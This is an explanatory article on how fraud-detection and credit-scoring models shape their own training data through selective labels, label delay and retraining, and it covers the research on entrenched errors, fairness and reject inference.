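# Feedback loops in AI systems that police fraud and credit and learn from their own decisions

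## How does a system that approves or blocks choose its own training data?

Banks, card processors and lenders use statistical models to decide which payments to let through and which loan applications to approve. Engineers train these models on past transactions or applications and their outcomes, using an algorithm that adjusts each model's parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reasonably well. The model then scores each new case, and the firm acts on the score. The firm later retrains the model on newer data, which its own decisions have shaped, because cardholders don't dispute payments that the system blocked and applicants don't repay loans that it refused. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data its later versions learn from.

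Such systems are common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found 81% of them adopting AI, including the 41% that were only piloting it. For fraud detection the figure was 57%, with 29% in full deployment and 28% in pilots or development. For credit risk and underwriting it was 54%, with 26% in full deployment and 28% in pilots or development. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported their own AI use, and the Centre's researchers acknowledge that firms keener on AI were probably more likely to respond.

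### One payment and one loan

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who was a manager at the payment company Stripe, described how Stripe screens card payments. When a buyer enters a card number on a shop's website, Stripe's software computes thousands of features, which are recorded facts that might bear on fraud. They include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country where the bank issued the card, whether that address belongs to a known anonymising service, and how many times the card has been declined in the past day. The model uses these features to score how likely the payment is to end in a fraud dispute. In Manapat's example, Stripe blocks every payment that scores above 50.

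A payment below that threshold goes through and the shop ships the goods. If a thief used the card, the real cardholder eventually notices the charge and disputes it, and the money comes back out of the shop's account. This reversal, called a chargeback, supplies the label, which is the recorded outcome that engineers train a model to predict. If nobody disputes the payment, it stays in the records as legitimate.

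Some firms instead set the threshold so that they intervene on a fixed share of transactions. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the payments group Ant International that ranks transactions by risk and intervenes on the top 0.5%. The share is small because interventions inconvenience legitimate customers.

A loan application goes through the same steps more slowly. The lender records features such as income, existing debts and credit history, and a model, which lenders call a scorecard, estimates the probability of default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule as π(X) = 1 if R(X) > t and 0 otherwise, where X is the features, R(X) the estimated risk and t the threshold. For a lender, 1 means refuse. An approved applicant either keeps up the payments or falls behind, and how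 far behind counts as default is a convention. Scores built on credit-bureau data predict whether a person will go 90 or more days past due on any obligation within 24 months, according to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*.

Until the firm acts on a decision, it has the same information about every case: the features, score and decision. After that, only approved cases get an outcome, which serves as the training label. When engineers next assemble training data, they need cases with outcomes, so they leave out the blocked and refused ones, even if nobody intends to select the data this way.

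Researchers use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are known for only some cases because an earlier decision determined which outcomes could occur or be seen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released the defendant. A blocked or refused case's censored outcome is the outcome it would have had if approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two interpretations of this outcome, one in which it exists for everybody but is hidden and another in which it comes into being only with acceptance. A blocked payment fits the first interpretation fairly well, since the person typing the card number either was or was not entitled to use it. A refused loan fits the second because there was never a debt to repay, so asking about the applicant's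 "true" outcome means asking what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan.

A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) combines loans issued and applications rejected in 2012 by the American online lender LendingClub, for a total of 390,644 applications. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, so the records hold no repayment outcomes for them. The default rate across all applications would have been 2.2% if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted on a loan, and 88.6% if all of them had. The recorded outcomes can't rule out either extreme, though both are absurd as guesses about borrowers.

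### What the operator can count

A false positive is a good case that the system blocked, such as an honest customer's payment. A false negative is a bad case that it let through. Precision and recall measure how well the system does. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were bad, and recall is the share of all bad cases that the system blocked.

Manapat illustrates them with invented figures for a million payments, which look like this if the system blocks everything above the threshold:

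| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed (900,000) | 10,000 | 890,000 | Both numbers, once disputes have arrived |
| Blocked (100,000) | 80,000 | 20,000 | Only the total |

Precision is 80,000 / 100,000, or 0.80. Recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89. Both calculations need the 80,000, which is exactly the number that blocking conceals. (Manapat estimates it by random release, which means letting a few cases through by a recorded chance in order to see their outcomes.)

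The operator can't calculate the system's precision or recall without knowing x, the number of blocked payments that were fraudulent. The operator recorded 900,000 allowed payments, 10,000 disputes and 100,000 blocks, so precision is x / 100,000 and recall is x / (x + 10,000). If x is 80,000, the system looks excellent, with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.89. If x is 20,000, the system blocks four honest customers for every fraudulent one and precision falls to 0.20, but recall still looks respectable at 0.67. The operator's records would be identical in both cases.

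Testing the model on approved cases has the same problem. Engineers normally check a model on a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training. In lending, the labelled data come from applicants whom an earlier scorecard rated least risky, so the holdout set has too few of the people a lender most needs to judge. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such a test overstates how well a scorecard will perform on all applicants.

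The two errors also differ in whether they give the next model something to learn from. When the system wrongly approves a thief's payment, a chargeback follows, usually within months. When it wrongly approves a bad borrower, the missed instalments show up in the lender's accounts. Both mistakes become labelled examples for the next model. A wrong refusal triggers no such event. It may lead to complaints, and Manapat imagines a business calling to say that the system is blocking its known good customers, but a complaint is not a label, and a customer may simply use another card. In the table above, each of the 10,000 missed frauds would be recorded with the amount lost, but there would be no record of the 20,000 lost sales.

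*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) names bank lending and card fraud among the settings with this one-sided feedback. It argues that the learner collects too few examples in the regions where it wrongly refuses people, so it may never correct itself even if feedback keeps arriving. The paper considers this more serious than the imbalance between good and bad labels, which practitioners tend to see as the problem. (The paper treats approval as the positive prediction, so its false negatives are false positives in the fraud vocabulary used here.) Learning theorists have long studied a simplified version of the problem, called "apple tasting", in which the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. *Apple Tasting* (2024) credits Helmbold and colleagues with the first treatment, in 2000.

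### Why an outcome is missing

The harm done by missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Kozodoi and colleagues state for credit. Let X be the applicant's recorded features, let y be 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and let a be 1 if the lender observes the outcome and 0 if not.

Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a), meaning that approval depends on neither the features nor the outcome. A lender would produce such data by approving applicants by lottery, but lenders almost never do this, and Kozodoi and colleagues exclude the case for ordinary credit scoring.

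Outcomes are missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), meaning that once the recorded features X are known, whether an outcome y is missing doesn't depend on the outcome itself. The name is misleading because the decision doesn't have to be random. A lender meets the condition if it always follows the same scorecard and uses nothing outside the file. It can also change scorecards over the years if it documents every change.

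Repayment outcomes are missing not at random if P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X). This happens when something outside the file influenced the decision and is also related to repayment. The standard example is a clerk who overrides a favourable score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment, an English court's order to pay a debt, which the model's data do not include.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on file, and 200 of them have such a judgment. The clerk refuses those 200. Of the 800 who get loans, 40 default, so a model trained on the results learns a default rate of 5% for applicants like these. If the other 200 had received loans, 60 would have defaulted, so the true rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The error costs the lender nothing while the clerk still screens applicants, but it starts to cost money when the lender, encouraged by the model's record, removes the clerk and relies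 on the score alone.

More data of the same kind would not help, because another million applicants approved by the same clerk would still show the 5%. Mansouri argues more generally that even unlimited data from one observation process can leave the risk in the whole population unresolved. A lender also can't easily tell from its files which situation it is in, because the files by definition omit the deciding factor. Fraud teams face the same uncertainty wherever people review payments by hand, as Stripe's product allows, because what a reviewer learned in a phone call may never reach the database.

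Data that are missing at random are easier to work with, but a strict threshold removes much of that benefit. Estimating what refused applicants would have done requires some approved applicants who resemble them. Liu and colleagues call this requirement overlap, meaning that for every combination of features that occurs, each decision must have had some real chance of being taken. A rule that refuses everyone past a cutoff gives them no chance of approval. In Mansouri's LendingClub data, 180,903 applications, or 46%, came from people who scored below the lender's minimum of 660 on FICO, a widely used American credit score, and none of them received a loan. Any estimate of how they would have repaid is an extrapolation from people with better scores. Methods that attempt this are called reject inference.

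### Outcomes that arrive late

Some labels are missing only temporarily because of label delay, the time between a decision and the arrival of its outcome. In Manapat's account, engineers who train a fraud model on December 31 use payments from January to September and test it on October's. They leave out November and December as a buffer of about 60 days, because a cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a strange charge. When the model goes live, its test results are therefore based on payments at least two months old.

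A 60-day buffer is a compromise between catching late disputes and training on recent data. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a transaction, according to Stripe's *How disputes work* and *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from Adyen, another payment company. Adyen's guide also lists some Visa and Mastercard cases where the limit is 540 days. If a dispute arrives on day 90, a model trained on day 60 will already have learned from that payment as an example of honest behaviour.

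Credit outcomes take even longer to appear. The Federal Reserve describes scoring models whose developers typically measure performance over 18 to 24 months. On that schedule, a lender that loosens its rule in January can't fully assess the borrowers it let in until at least the summer of the following year. Regulated firms also validate software changes slowly, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the combined wait, from spotting a possible problem to confirming it against real outcomes, at six months or longer in some cases.

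Until it arrives, a late label looks the same in a database as a censored one. Prati and de Faria (2026) distinguish the two in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. Their example of delay is a fraud chargeback confirmed after weeks, and their example of censoring is credit underwriting, where the model's own decisions censor the labels. They warn that scoring a model only on cases with known labels can mislead in both situations. Waiting long enough solves only the problem of delay, because a firm never learns the outcome of a loan it didn't make.

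### Fixed models, retrained models and agents

How much a system's decisions feed back into it depends on the kind of system. Engineers train a fixed model once and don't update it. Like any other model's, its decisions prevent some outcomes from being observed, which makes its performance hard to measure, but these gaps cannot change the model. They can still affect the people it scores. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that a borrower who repays gets a better credit score and one who defaults gets a worse one, while a refused applicant has no chance to do either.

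A model retrained on its own results is more exposed to feedback, because each version learns from the cases that earlier versions approved. The *Classification* notes that even a retrained model would have no feedback loop if cases entered the training data with their outcomes regardless of what the system had decided. In Manapat's example, Stripe's engineers repeat their procedure a year later with the same features and algorithm, and the new model tests much worse. He says fraudsters do adapt, but he attributes a drop that large to the first model, which had changed the data by blocking payments all year.

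A monitoring agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that investigates cases with tools and acts on them with little or no human approval. Unlike a scoring model, which takes a set list of features and returns a number, an agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps, queries databases or other software, and revises its approach based on the results. It therefore also helps determine which facts about a case are collected. Its owner may retrain it or leave it fixed.

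In the Cambridge survey, 52% of firms reported actively adopting agentic AI, the broader class that includes monitoring agents. That figure combines the 29% that were piloting agents and the 23% that had moved to wider deployment. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about agents in any part of the business, including customer service and software development, so the 52% does not measure how many firms have agents that can block a payment or turn down a loan.

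## How do errors become entrenched when the system is retrained?

Engineers who retrain a model must decide how to treat the cases that earlier versions blocked. Some leave these cases out of the training data because their outcomes were never observed. Others label them as fraud, assuming the system was right to block them. These practices entrench different errors, because the first removes evidence from the training data and the second adds fraud labels that nobody verified.

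### Leaving blocked cases out

Stripe's engineers retrained their fraud model without the payments that the first model had blocked, so the second model's only examples of fraud were those the first had missed. The retrained model, whose test results fell sharply after a year, also performed badly in production, according to Manapat.

In an invented example of a million payments, fraud made up 9% of all payments but only 1.1% of those that got through. The first model had allowed these frauds because they looked like honest payments, so they were also an unrepresentative sample of fraud.

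Suppose that 50,000 of the million payments came through an anonymising service, and that 40,000 of those, or 80%, were fraudulent. The first model blocks all but 2,000 of the 50,000. Those 2,000 have other, reassuring features, such as a long-standing customer account, and only 100 of them turn out to be fraudulent. The fraud rate for anonymised payments in the next model's training data is therefore 5%. If engineers replace the first model with this one, it will rate such payments as only mildly suspicious and let through a lot of fraud that the first model would have blocked.

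The test had probably become harder too. Engineers checked the second model on October payments that the first model had already filtered, so the easy frauds were missing from the test as well as from the training data. Manapat gives no figures for the decline, and it's impossible to say how much of it came from a worse model and how much from a harder test. But the bad results in production suggest that the model was worse.

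When the second model lets fraud through, a third model can learn from the resulting chargebacks that anonymised payments are dangerous. Wrong refusals produce no such evidence of the mistake, so they can persist through any number of retrainings.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, yet the lender still refuses 90% of them. In the example, 90% of applicants have x = −1 and the other 10% have x = 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to a maximum B. It gives each applicant a score of θx and a repayment probability of σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.

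Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss. For an applicant who repays, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to repayment. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ is 0 or more, the slope is positive and the loss rises as θ goes from 0 to B. Training therefore sets θ to 0, so every applicant scores 0 and gets a loan.

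If the lender starts with any θ above 0, applicants of type −1 have negative scores, so the lender refuses them all and sees outcomes only for type 1, who all repay. The average loss on those cases is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 3, the model's estimated chance of repayment is 95% for the accepted type and 5% for the refused type. Every outcome the lender has recorded is consistent with the model, and further retraining changes nothing.

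The example depends on a very rigid model. The model has only one number to adjust, so anything that raises the estimate for one type lowers it for the other. A model with a separate constant term might have carried over the good record of accepted applicants to the refused ones. The proposition shows that the worst case is as bad as the range of θ allows, even if applicants never react to the model, but it doesn't establish how often real lenders reach that point.

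Simulations with less artificial models produce the same trap. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, trained a first model on data that contained no good applicants from a group making up 15% of the population. That model refused everyone in the group, and so did every later model through repeated rounds of data collection and retraining. The researchers call this censoring. They also produced it by changing the approval criteria for a single round and, separately, by shifting one feature's values for the group in the initial data.

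They measured each system by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is guessing). The lender can calculate it only on the data it has collected. The simulation could also calculate it on a fair sample of everyone:

| Simulated system | AUC on collected data | AUC on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Representative starting data | 0.795 | 0.756 |
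| No good applicants from the group at the start | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| Approval criteria changed for one round | 0.790 | 0.638 |
| One feature shifted for the group | 0.787 | 0.614 |

A lender looking at the first column would have no reason to worry, and might even prefer the system in the second row to the healthy one. (The healthy comparison runs for the last two rows scored 0.774 and 0.756 on collected data, so in each case the system that shut out the group looked slightly better.)

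Bad records can also start the process. In another of their examples, 70 of 100 similar applicants would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those repayments as defaults. The data therefore contain only 42 repayments, so a model that approves people who are more likely than not to repay refuses all 100. After that, it collects no more records about such people.

Chien and colleagues say that persistent refusal isn't always a mistake, since some of these groups may really be bad risks, but the lender can't tell whether they are. They connect the problem to the roughly 26 million Americans whom lenders call "credit invisible", who can't get credit because they have no credit history and so can't build one.

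### Recording blocked cases as fraud

The second practice keeps the blocked cases in the training data, so the new model retains what its predecessor learned about anonymised payments. But it also trains the new model on false fraud labels for every honest customer its predecessor blocked.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice as common and tests its effects. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their data covered eight months and more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained the first model on the first three months, set its threshold using the fourth and tested it on the fifth. They then moved everything forward by a month and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. From the second round on, they labelled as fraud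 both the frauds that earlier models had missed and everyone those models had flagged.

In each round, Pombal and colleagues set the threshold so that the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the system flags, was 5% on the available labels. Banks usually ask for such a limit to avoid driving customers away. The true rate rose well above 5%. For older applicants, it went from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For younger applicants, they print 15% for both rounds, which can't be right because they also describe a threefold increase. The first figure is probably a misprint for 5%, where the scale of their chart begins. An operator relying on the recorded labels would have believed throughout that the rate was 5%.

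If 1% of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, there are 1,000 frauds and 99,000 honest applicants. A model with a 5% false positive rate flags 4,950 of the honest applicants, who are then labelled as fraudsters. All 1,000 frauds end up with the same label, either because the model flagged them or because it missed them and they were discovered later. As a result, 83% of the people labelled as fraudsters are honest.

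The threshold then makes things worse. Honest people whom the old model flagged no longer count as honest in the data, so they no longer count as false positives. To reach 5% on the remaining honest applicants, the engineers have to lower the threshold and flag another slice of them. If the new model ranks applicants much as the old one did, its true false positive rate is 5% plus 5% of the other 95%, or 9.75%. After k rounds the rate is

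1 − 0.95^k,

which gives 5%, 9.75%, 14.3% and 18.5% over four rounds. This is an idealised calculation for applicants as a whole, but it lands between the 15% and 30% that Pombal and colleagues report for their two age groups. It also suggests that much of the damage would occur even if retraining left the model's ranking of applicants untouched, because the mislabelled cases corrupt the yardstick as well as the lessons. The timing in the experiment fits: according to Pombal and colleagues' poster, the false labels entered the data used for setting thresholds one round before they entered the training data.

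It is less clear why older applicants fared worse. Pombal and colleagues mention that fraudsters often pose as older people, who tend to have larger credit lines, so honest older applicants may look more like the fraud in the records. The gap grew from around three percentage points in the first round (if the misprint is a 5) to fifteen in the last.

The researchers tried to close the gap between the age groups by giving each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise their false positive rates. The rates became equal on the recorded labels, so the fix would have looked successful to the operator, but on the true labels the gap still tended to widen as errors accumulated. The researchers also tried discarding older training data, as many firms do to save storage and computing. That seemed to narrow the difference between the believed and true rates, but it widened the gap between the age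 groups. The choice of data window matters for fairness in other settings too. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Bilionis and colleagues that found different fairness patterns when models learned from all past data than when they learned from only the latest batch.

The experiment covers one bank, one type of fraud and eight months. The bank had its own model in production at the time, and Pombal and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the applications that this model rejected. If some of the "true" labels were really past decisions, the true rates are approximate. The ratchet doesn't depend on these details, though, because it requires only a fixed target for false positives and a rule that turns flags into fraud labels.

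### When people made the first decisions

Many models are first trained on decisions that people made, and the two practices can then have opposite effects. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) argue that, contrary to common belief, a model trained on a prejudiced person's decisions need not inherit the prejudice.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 loan applicants have files that look identical. Each applicant also has an interview, which nobody records. In each group, 500 applicants interview well, and 90% of them would repay. The other 500 interview poorly, and 70% of them would repay, so the true repayment rate for each group is 80%. A loan officer accepts applicants from group A if their chance of repaying is above 65%, so all of them get loans. The officer requires 75% from group B, and so lends only to the 500 who interviewed well.

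Among the approved loans, 80% of group A and 90% of group B repaid, so a model trained on them favours group B, the group that the officer discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. If engineers instead record the refused applicants as defaulters, group B's repayment rate falls to 450 in 1,000, or 45%, and the model reproduces the officer's prejudice. It also reproduces that prejudice if engineers train it to predict the officer's decision rather than repayment.

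Rambachan and Roth prove the general result for police searches and illustrate it with simulations on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They assume that outcomes are recorded without bias and that the official's unrecorded impressions predict those outcomes. If the officer refused people in group B at random, 80% of those approved would repay, and there would be no reversal.

Group B's advantage would not last either. Once a model makes the decisions from the file alone, the lender no longer selects applicants by interview. It accepts members of group B who would have interviewed badly, some of them default, and the estimated repayment rate falls from 90% to the true 80%. The mistaken estimate of 45% is not corrected in this way, because a lender that believes it makes no loans to group B and so gets no new data on whether they repay.

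### A runaway loop in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear mathematical account of how a small difference can grow unchecked in a predictive system. It models software that sends patrols to wherever past records predict crime. The paper builds on earlier simulations by Lum and Isaac, who found that PredPol, a commercial program of this kind, would keep sending police to the same parts of Oakland, California.

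In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area, discovering a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B. If so, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The sensible goal is for patrols to be proportional to crime, so that an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the visits.

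If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols. Instead, the share going to A settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black, the historical incident counts for the two Oakland areas with the most records, the share would settle close to 62% despite the equal crime rates. The officer's discoveries never correct the initial records because the officer makes them in proportion to the visits each area gets.

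If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B with probability 1.

The proof looks only at the days when a ball goes into the urn. If the current share of red balls is x, the chance that the new ball is red is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

Starting from x = 0.5, this is 0.10 / 0.21, or 47.6%, which happens to be the correct share of patrols for A. But the urn doesn't stop there. When x reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, and the share keeps falling. A theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund says that the long-run share must be a root of a quadratic, which in this case simplifies to

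(λ_A − λ_B) x(1 − x) = 0.

The only roots are 0 and 1, so no split between the areas can last. The theorem also implies that the urn settles at the root where the quadratic slopes downwards, which is 0 when B has more crime and 1 when A does.

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the patrols went. Adding these to the model weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. For the two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, so the first should get 56.7% of patrols. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols. With discovered incidents alone, every patrol in their urn simulations went to the first area.

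Their correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The chance of adding a red ball is then x · λ_A · (1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x) · λ_B · x. The patrol shares cancel, so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. In practice, if police spend 90% of their days in one area, the software should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there. Engineers could instead keep every incident but give it less weight the more often police patrol the area, a form of inverse propensity weighting. In the simulations, the corrected urns approached the right shares, and so did PredPol when the researchers filtered its inputs in the same way, although its predictions remained noisy.

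The urn model doesn't fit payments and loans exactly, because a patrol creates records where it goes, whereas blocking a payment prevents a record. The closest match in finance is a team of investigators who look into the accounts that a model flags and feed the confirmed cases back to it. A bank that sends its investigators wherever they last found fraud, and counts only what they find, creates the same feedback loop as the urn model. Recording every blocked case as fraud is worse, because every block then counts as fraud whether or not anyone committed it.

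The correction also relies on patrols being random, so that each area gets some visits and a few records from a neglected area can stand for the many that nobody made. A lender that never accepts anyone below a cutoff has no records from below it to reweight. Ensign and colleagues also assume that police and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. They acknowledge that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, so the correction might fail.

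### Fairness measured on the people who got through

Until recently, most research on long-term fairness, which studies how decisions affect groups over many rounds, assumed that outcomes were visible for everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops that assumption and proves that a lender can find no disparity among accepted applicants even when one exists in the whole population.

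Equality of opportunity, a common measure of fairness, compares the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who get a loan. If a lender calculates it only on people whose repayment outcomes it knows, the disparity is always zero, even if the lender treats the groups differently, because everyone in the calculation got a loan and the share is 100% in both groups.

The paper's lending simulation gives borrowers a score from 1 to 10, which rises by one when they repay, falls by one when they default and stays the same when the lender refuses them. An ordinary learning algorithm with no fairness goal produced an average disparity of 0.38, meaning a gap of 38 percentage points between the groups' creditworthy applicants. Three algorithms designed to keep disparity below 0.05, using outcomes from accepted applicants, produced disparities of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, even though the disparity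 calculated from those outcomes was within the limit.

The paper's own method estimates the missing outcomes with a second model and discourages the lender from separating accepted and refused applicants too sharply. This reduced the disparity to 0.03, but the lender made much less money. Starting with 1,000 units, it finished with 1,246 on average, compared with about 1,627 for the algorithms that ignored the problem. A second simulation, of school admissions, used a different measure of disparity, and no method got it below 0.12, even one that had access to all the true outcomes. Most of that disparity came from the students' starting positions, which admissions decisions could do little to change.

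*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules that all seem like reasonable compromises on historical data, where a fairer rule always costs the lender something. It then evaluates each rule on the population the rule would produce after borrowers have had time to benefit from their loans. Some of the less fair rules turn out to be worse for both the lender and borrowers.

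If the rule aims to help the worst-off group and never reduces any group's acceptance rate, this depends mainly on disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point, where it expects neither to gain nor to lose. Lending to them must leave them in a state that costs the lender less in future than refusing them would. If the rule instead aims to equalise the groups, it may cut acceptances in the better-off group, and the gains from one group then have to outweigh the losses from the other. In tests on FICO data, rules that gave fairness only a little weight were worse for both sides when the lender counted costs only on accepted applicants.

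They also found that a lender's gains don't necessarily mean borrowers are better off. Some lenders count a correct refusal as a success, so their figures can improve when applicants become less creditworthy, because refusing them is then more often correct.

### When a loop corrects itself

Retraining can correct mistaken approvals because, as *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025) notes, a bank learns what happened to everyone it wrongly approved. Retraining can correct mistaken refusals only if the bank still approves someone from the misjudged group.

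Errors can become entrenched without any deliberate policy. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that hire one worker at a time, always choosing the candidate who looks best on the evidence so far. The firms have no prejudice, share all their hiring records and estimate separately for each group how qualifications relate to skill. The early data may, by chance, make a minority group look less skilled than it is. Firms then stop hiring from that group and learn nothing more about it, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation.

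If candidates' qualifications vary enough, an underrated group will occasionally produce someone so strong that a firm hires them anyway, and the result improves the estimate for the whole group. When the groups are the same size, this is enough to shrink the average loss per hire towards zero, because the total loss from bad hires grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. When one group is smaller, its candidates have to beat more rivals each time, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the firms keep making the same mistake.

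Lending is more forgiving in that a lender can approve everyone above the threshold, rather than just one applicant. But a loan applicant faces the same cutoff every day, while a candidate only has to beat that day's rivals, who may be weak. In the example where all applicants would repay, the refused applicants have identical files, so none stands out enough to be approved and teach the lender anything.

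Applicants can sometimes get approved by changing their features, if the lender tells them what to change. Chien and colleagues tested this approach, called recourse, and found that it worked best when the features cause repayment. Paying off a debt may make someone a better risk, and lending to that person then provides an accurate label. If the feature is only a sign of creditworthiness, people can improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

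Komiyama and Noda's remedy is a temporary subsidy for hiring people about whom firms know little. It ends once there is enough data for the natural variety among candidates to keep firms learning without it. The total subsidy stays almost constant however many people firms hire, whereas the total for a permanent subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires.

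## Can the missing outcomes of refused applicants be filled in?

Lenders still have the applications of people they refuse. Reject inference uses them to assign outcomes to those people, so that engineers can train the next scorecard on everyone who applied. This is much cheaper than lending to risky applicants to see whether they repay, but researchers still disagree about whether it works. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some people attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others expect a moderate improvement.

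### Copying outcomes from similar applicants

The simplest methods assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar files. Suppose engineers train a model on a lender's accepted borrowers and use it to sort all 2,000 past applicants into three risk bands. The lender's old scorecard had accepted 900 of them, including some from each band:

| Risk band | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Refused |
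|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 25 (5%) | 200 |
| Medium | 300 | 45 (15%) | 400 |
| High | 100 | 30 (30%) | 500 |

Hard cutoff augmentation labels a refused applicant as a defaulter if the model's predicted risk is above a chosen cutoff, and as a repayer otherwise. The engineers then retrain the model on accepted and refused applicants together. If each applicant's predicted risk is the default rate for their band, a cutoff of 25% labels all 500 refused applicants in the high band as defaulters, even though 70% of the accepted applicants in that band repaid. A cutoff of 35% labels all 500 as repayers.

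Labelling refused applicants with the model's own predictions assumes that their outcomes are missing at random. Crook and Banasik (2002) point out in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* that if this is true, the labels barely change the model, because they came from it. They do make the model look more precise, since the statistics treat guessed outcomes as if the lender had observed them. If the assumption is false, the retrained model repeats the first model's errors with what looks like more evidence for them.

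Parceling assigns labels at random within each band, in proportion to a default rate that an analyst chooses. If refused applicants default at the same rate as accepted ones, 10 of those in the low band get the default label, along with 60 in the medium band and 150 in the high band. An analyst who thinks the lender had good reasons for its refusals can assume higher rates. The next model then learns these default rates for accepted and refused applicants combined:

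| Risk band | Refused default at the same rate | At 1.5 times the rate | At twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Medium | 15.0% | 19.3% | 23.6% |
| High | 30.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| All applicants | 16.0% | 21.5% | 27.0% |

If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 20%, it should lend to the medium band under the first two assumptions and refuse it under the third. Its records give it no reason to prefer one assumption over another. Parceling can cope with outcomes that are missing not at random if the analyst picks the right multiplier, but the lender doesn't know which one is right. With a multiplier of 1, each band's default rate is the same as before the analyst added the refused applicants.

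Reweighting gives extra weight to accepted applicants instead of assigning labels to refused ones. In a band with A accepted and R refused applicants, each accepted applicant gets a weight of (A + R) / A. The weights in the example are 1.4, 2.33 and 6, so the weighted number of defaults is 25 × 1.4 + 45 × 2.33 + 30 × 6, or 320 in 2,000. This is the same 16% that parceling gives with a multiplier of 1, because both methods assume that outcomes are missing at random. The weight is one divided by the band's acceptance rate, so reweighting is a form of inverse propensity weighting in which engineers estimate the propensities from past decisions.

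Reweighting fails when the old scorecard used information about repayment that the new model lacks, or when too few accepted applicants resemble the refused ones. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, showed this with unusually good data from a British lender that accepted almost everyone who applied during a period in 1997. They simulated a strict lender that took only the best-scoring fifth, accepting 1,289 applicants in the training sample and refusing 5,157. Only 167 of the accepted applicants looked more like refusals than acceptances, and those 167 had to stand for everyone the lender refused. Seventeen of them (10%) went bad, compared with 39% of the refused applicants. The 167 had presumably been accepted because of good points that the researchers' model of acceptance missed and that most of the refused applicants lacked.

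### When the refusal itself carries information

When a clerk refuses people because of court judgments that the file omits, the effect shows up in the data on accepted applicants. Applicants who look weak on file but get a loan anyway probably had something in their favour, so they default less often than their files suggest. Selection models, which build on work by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s, use this pattern to estimate how much more often the refused applicants would have defaulted.

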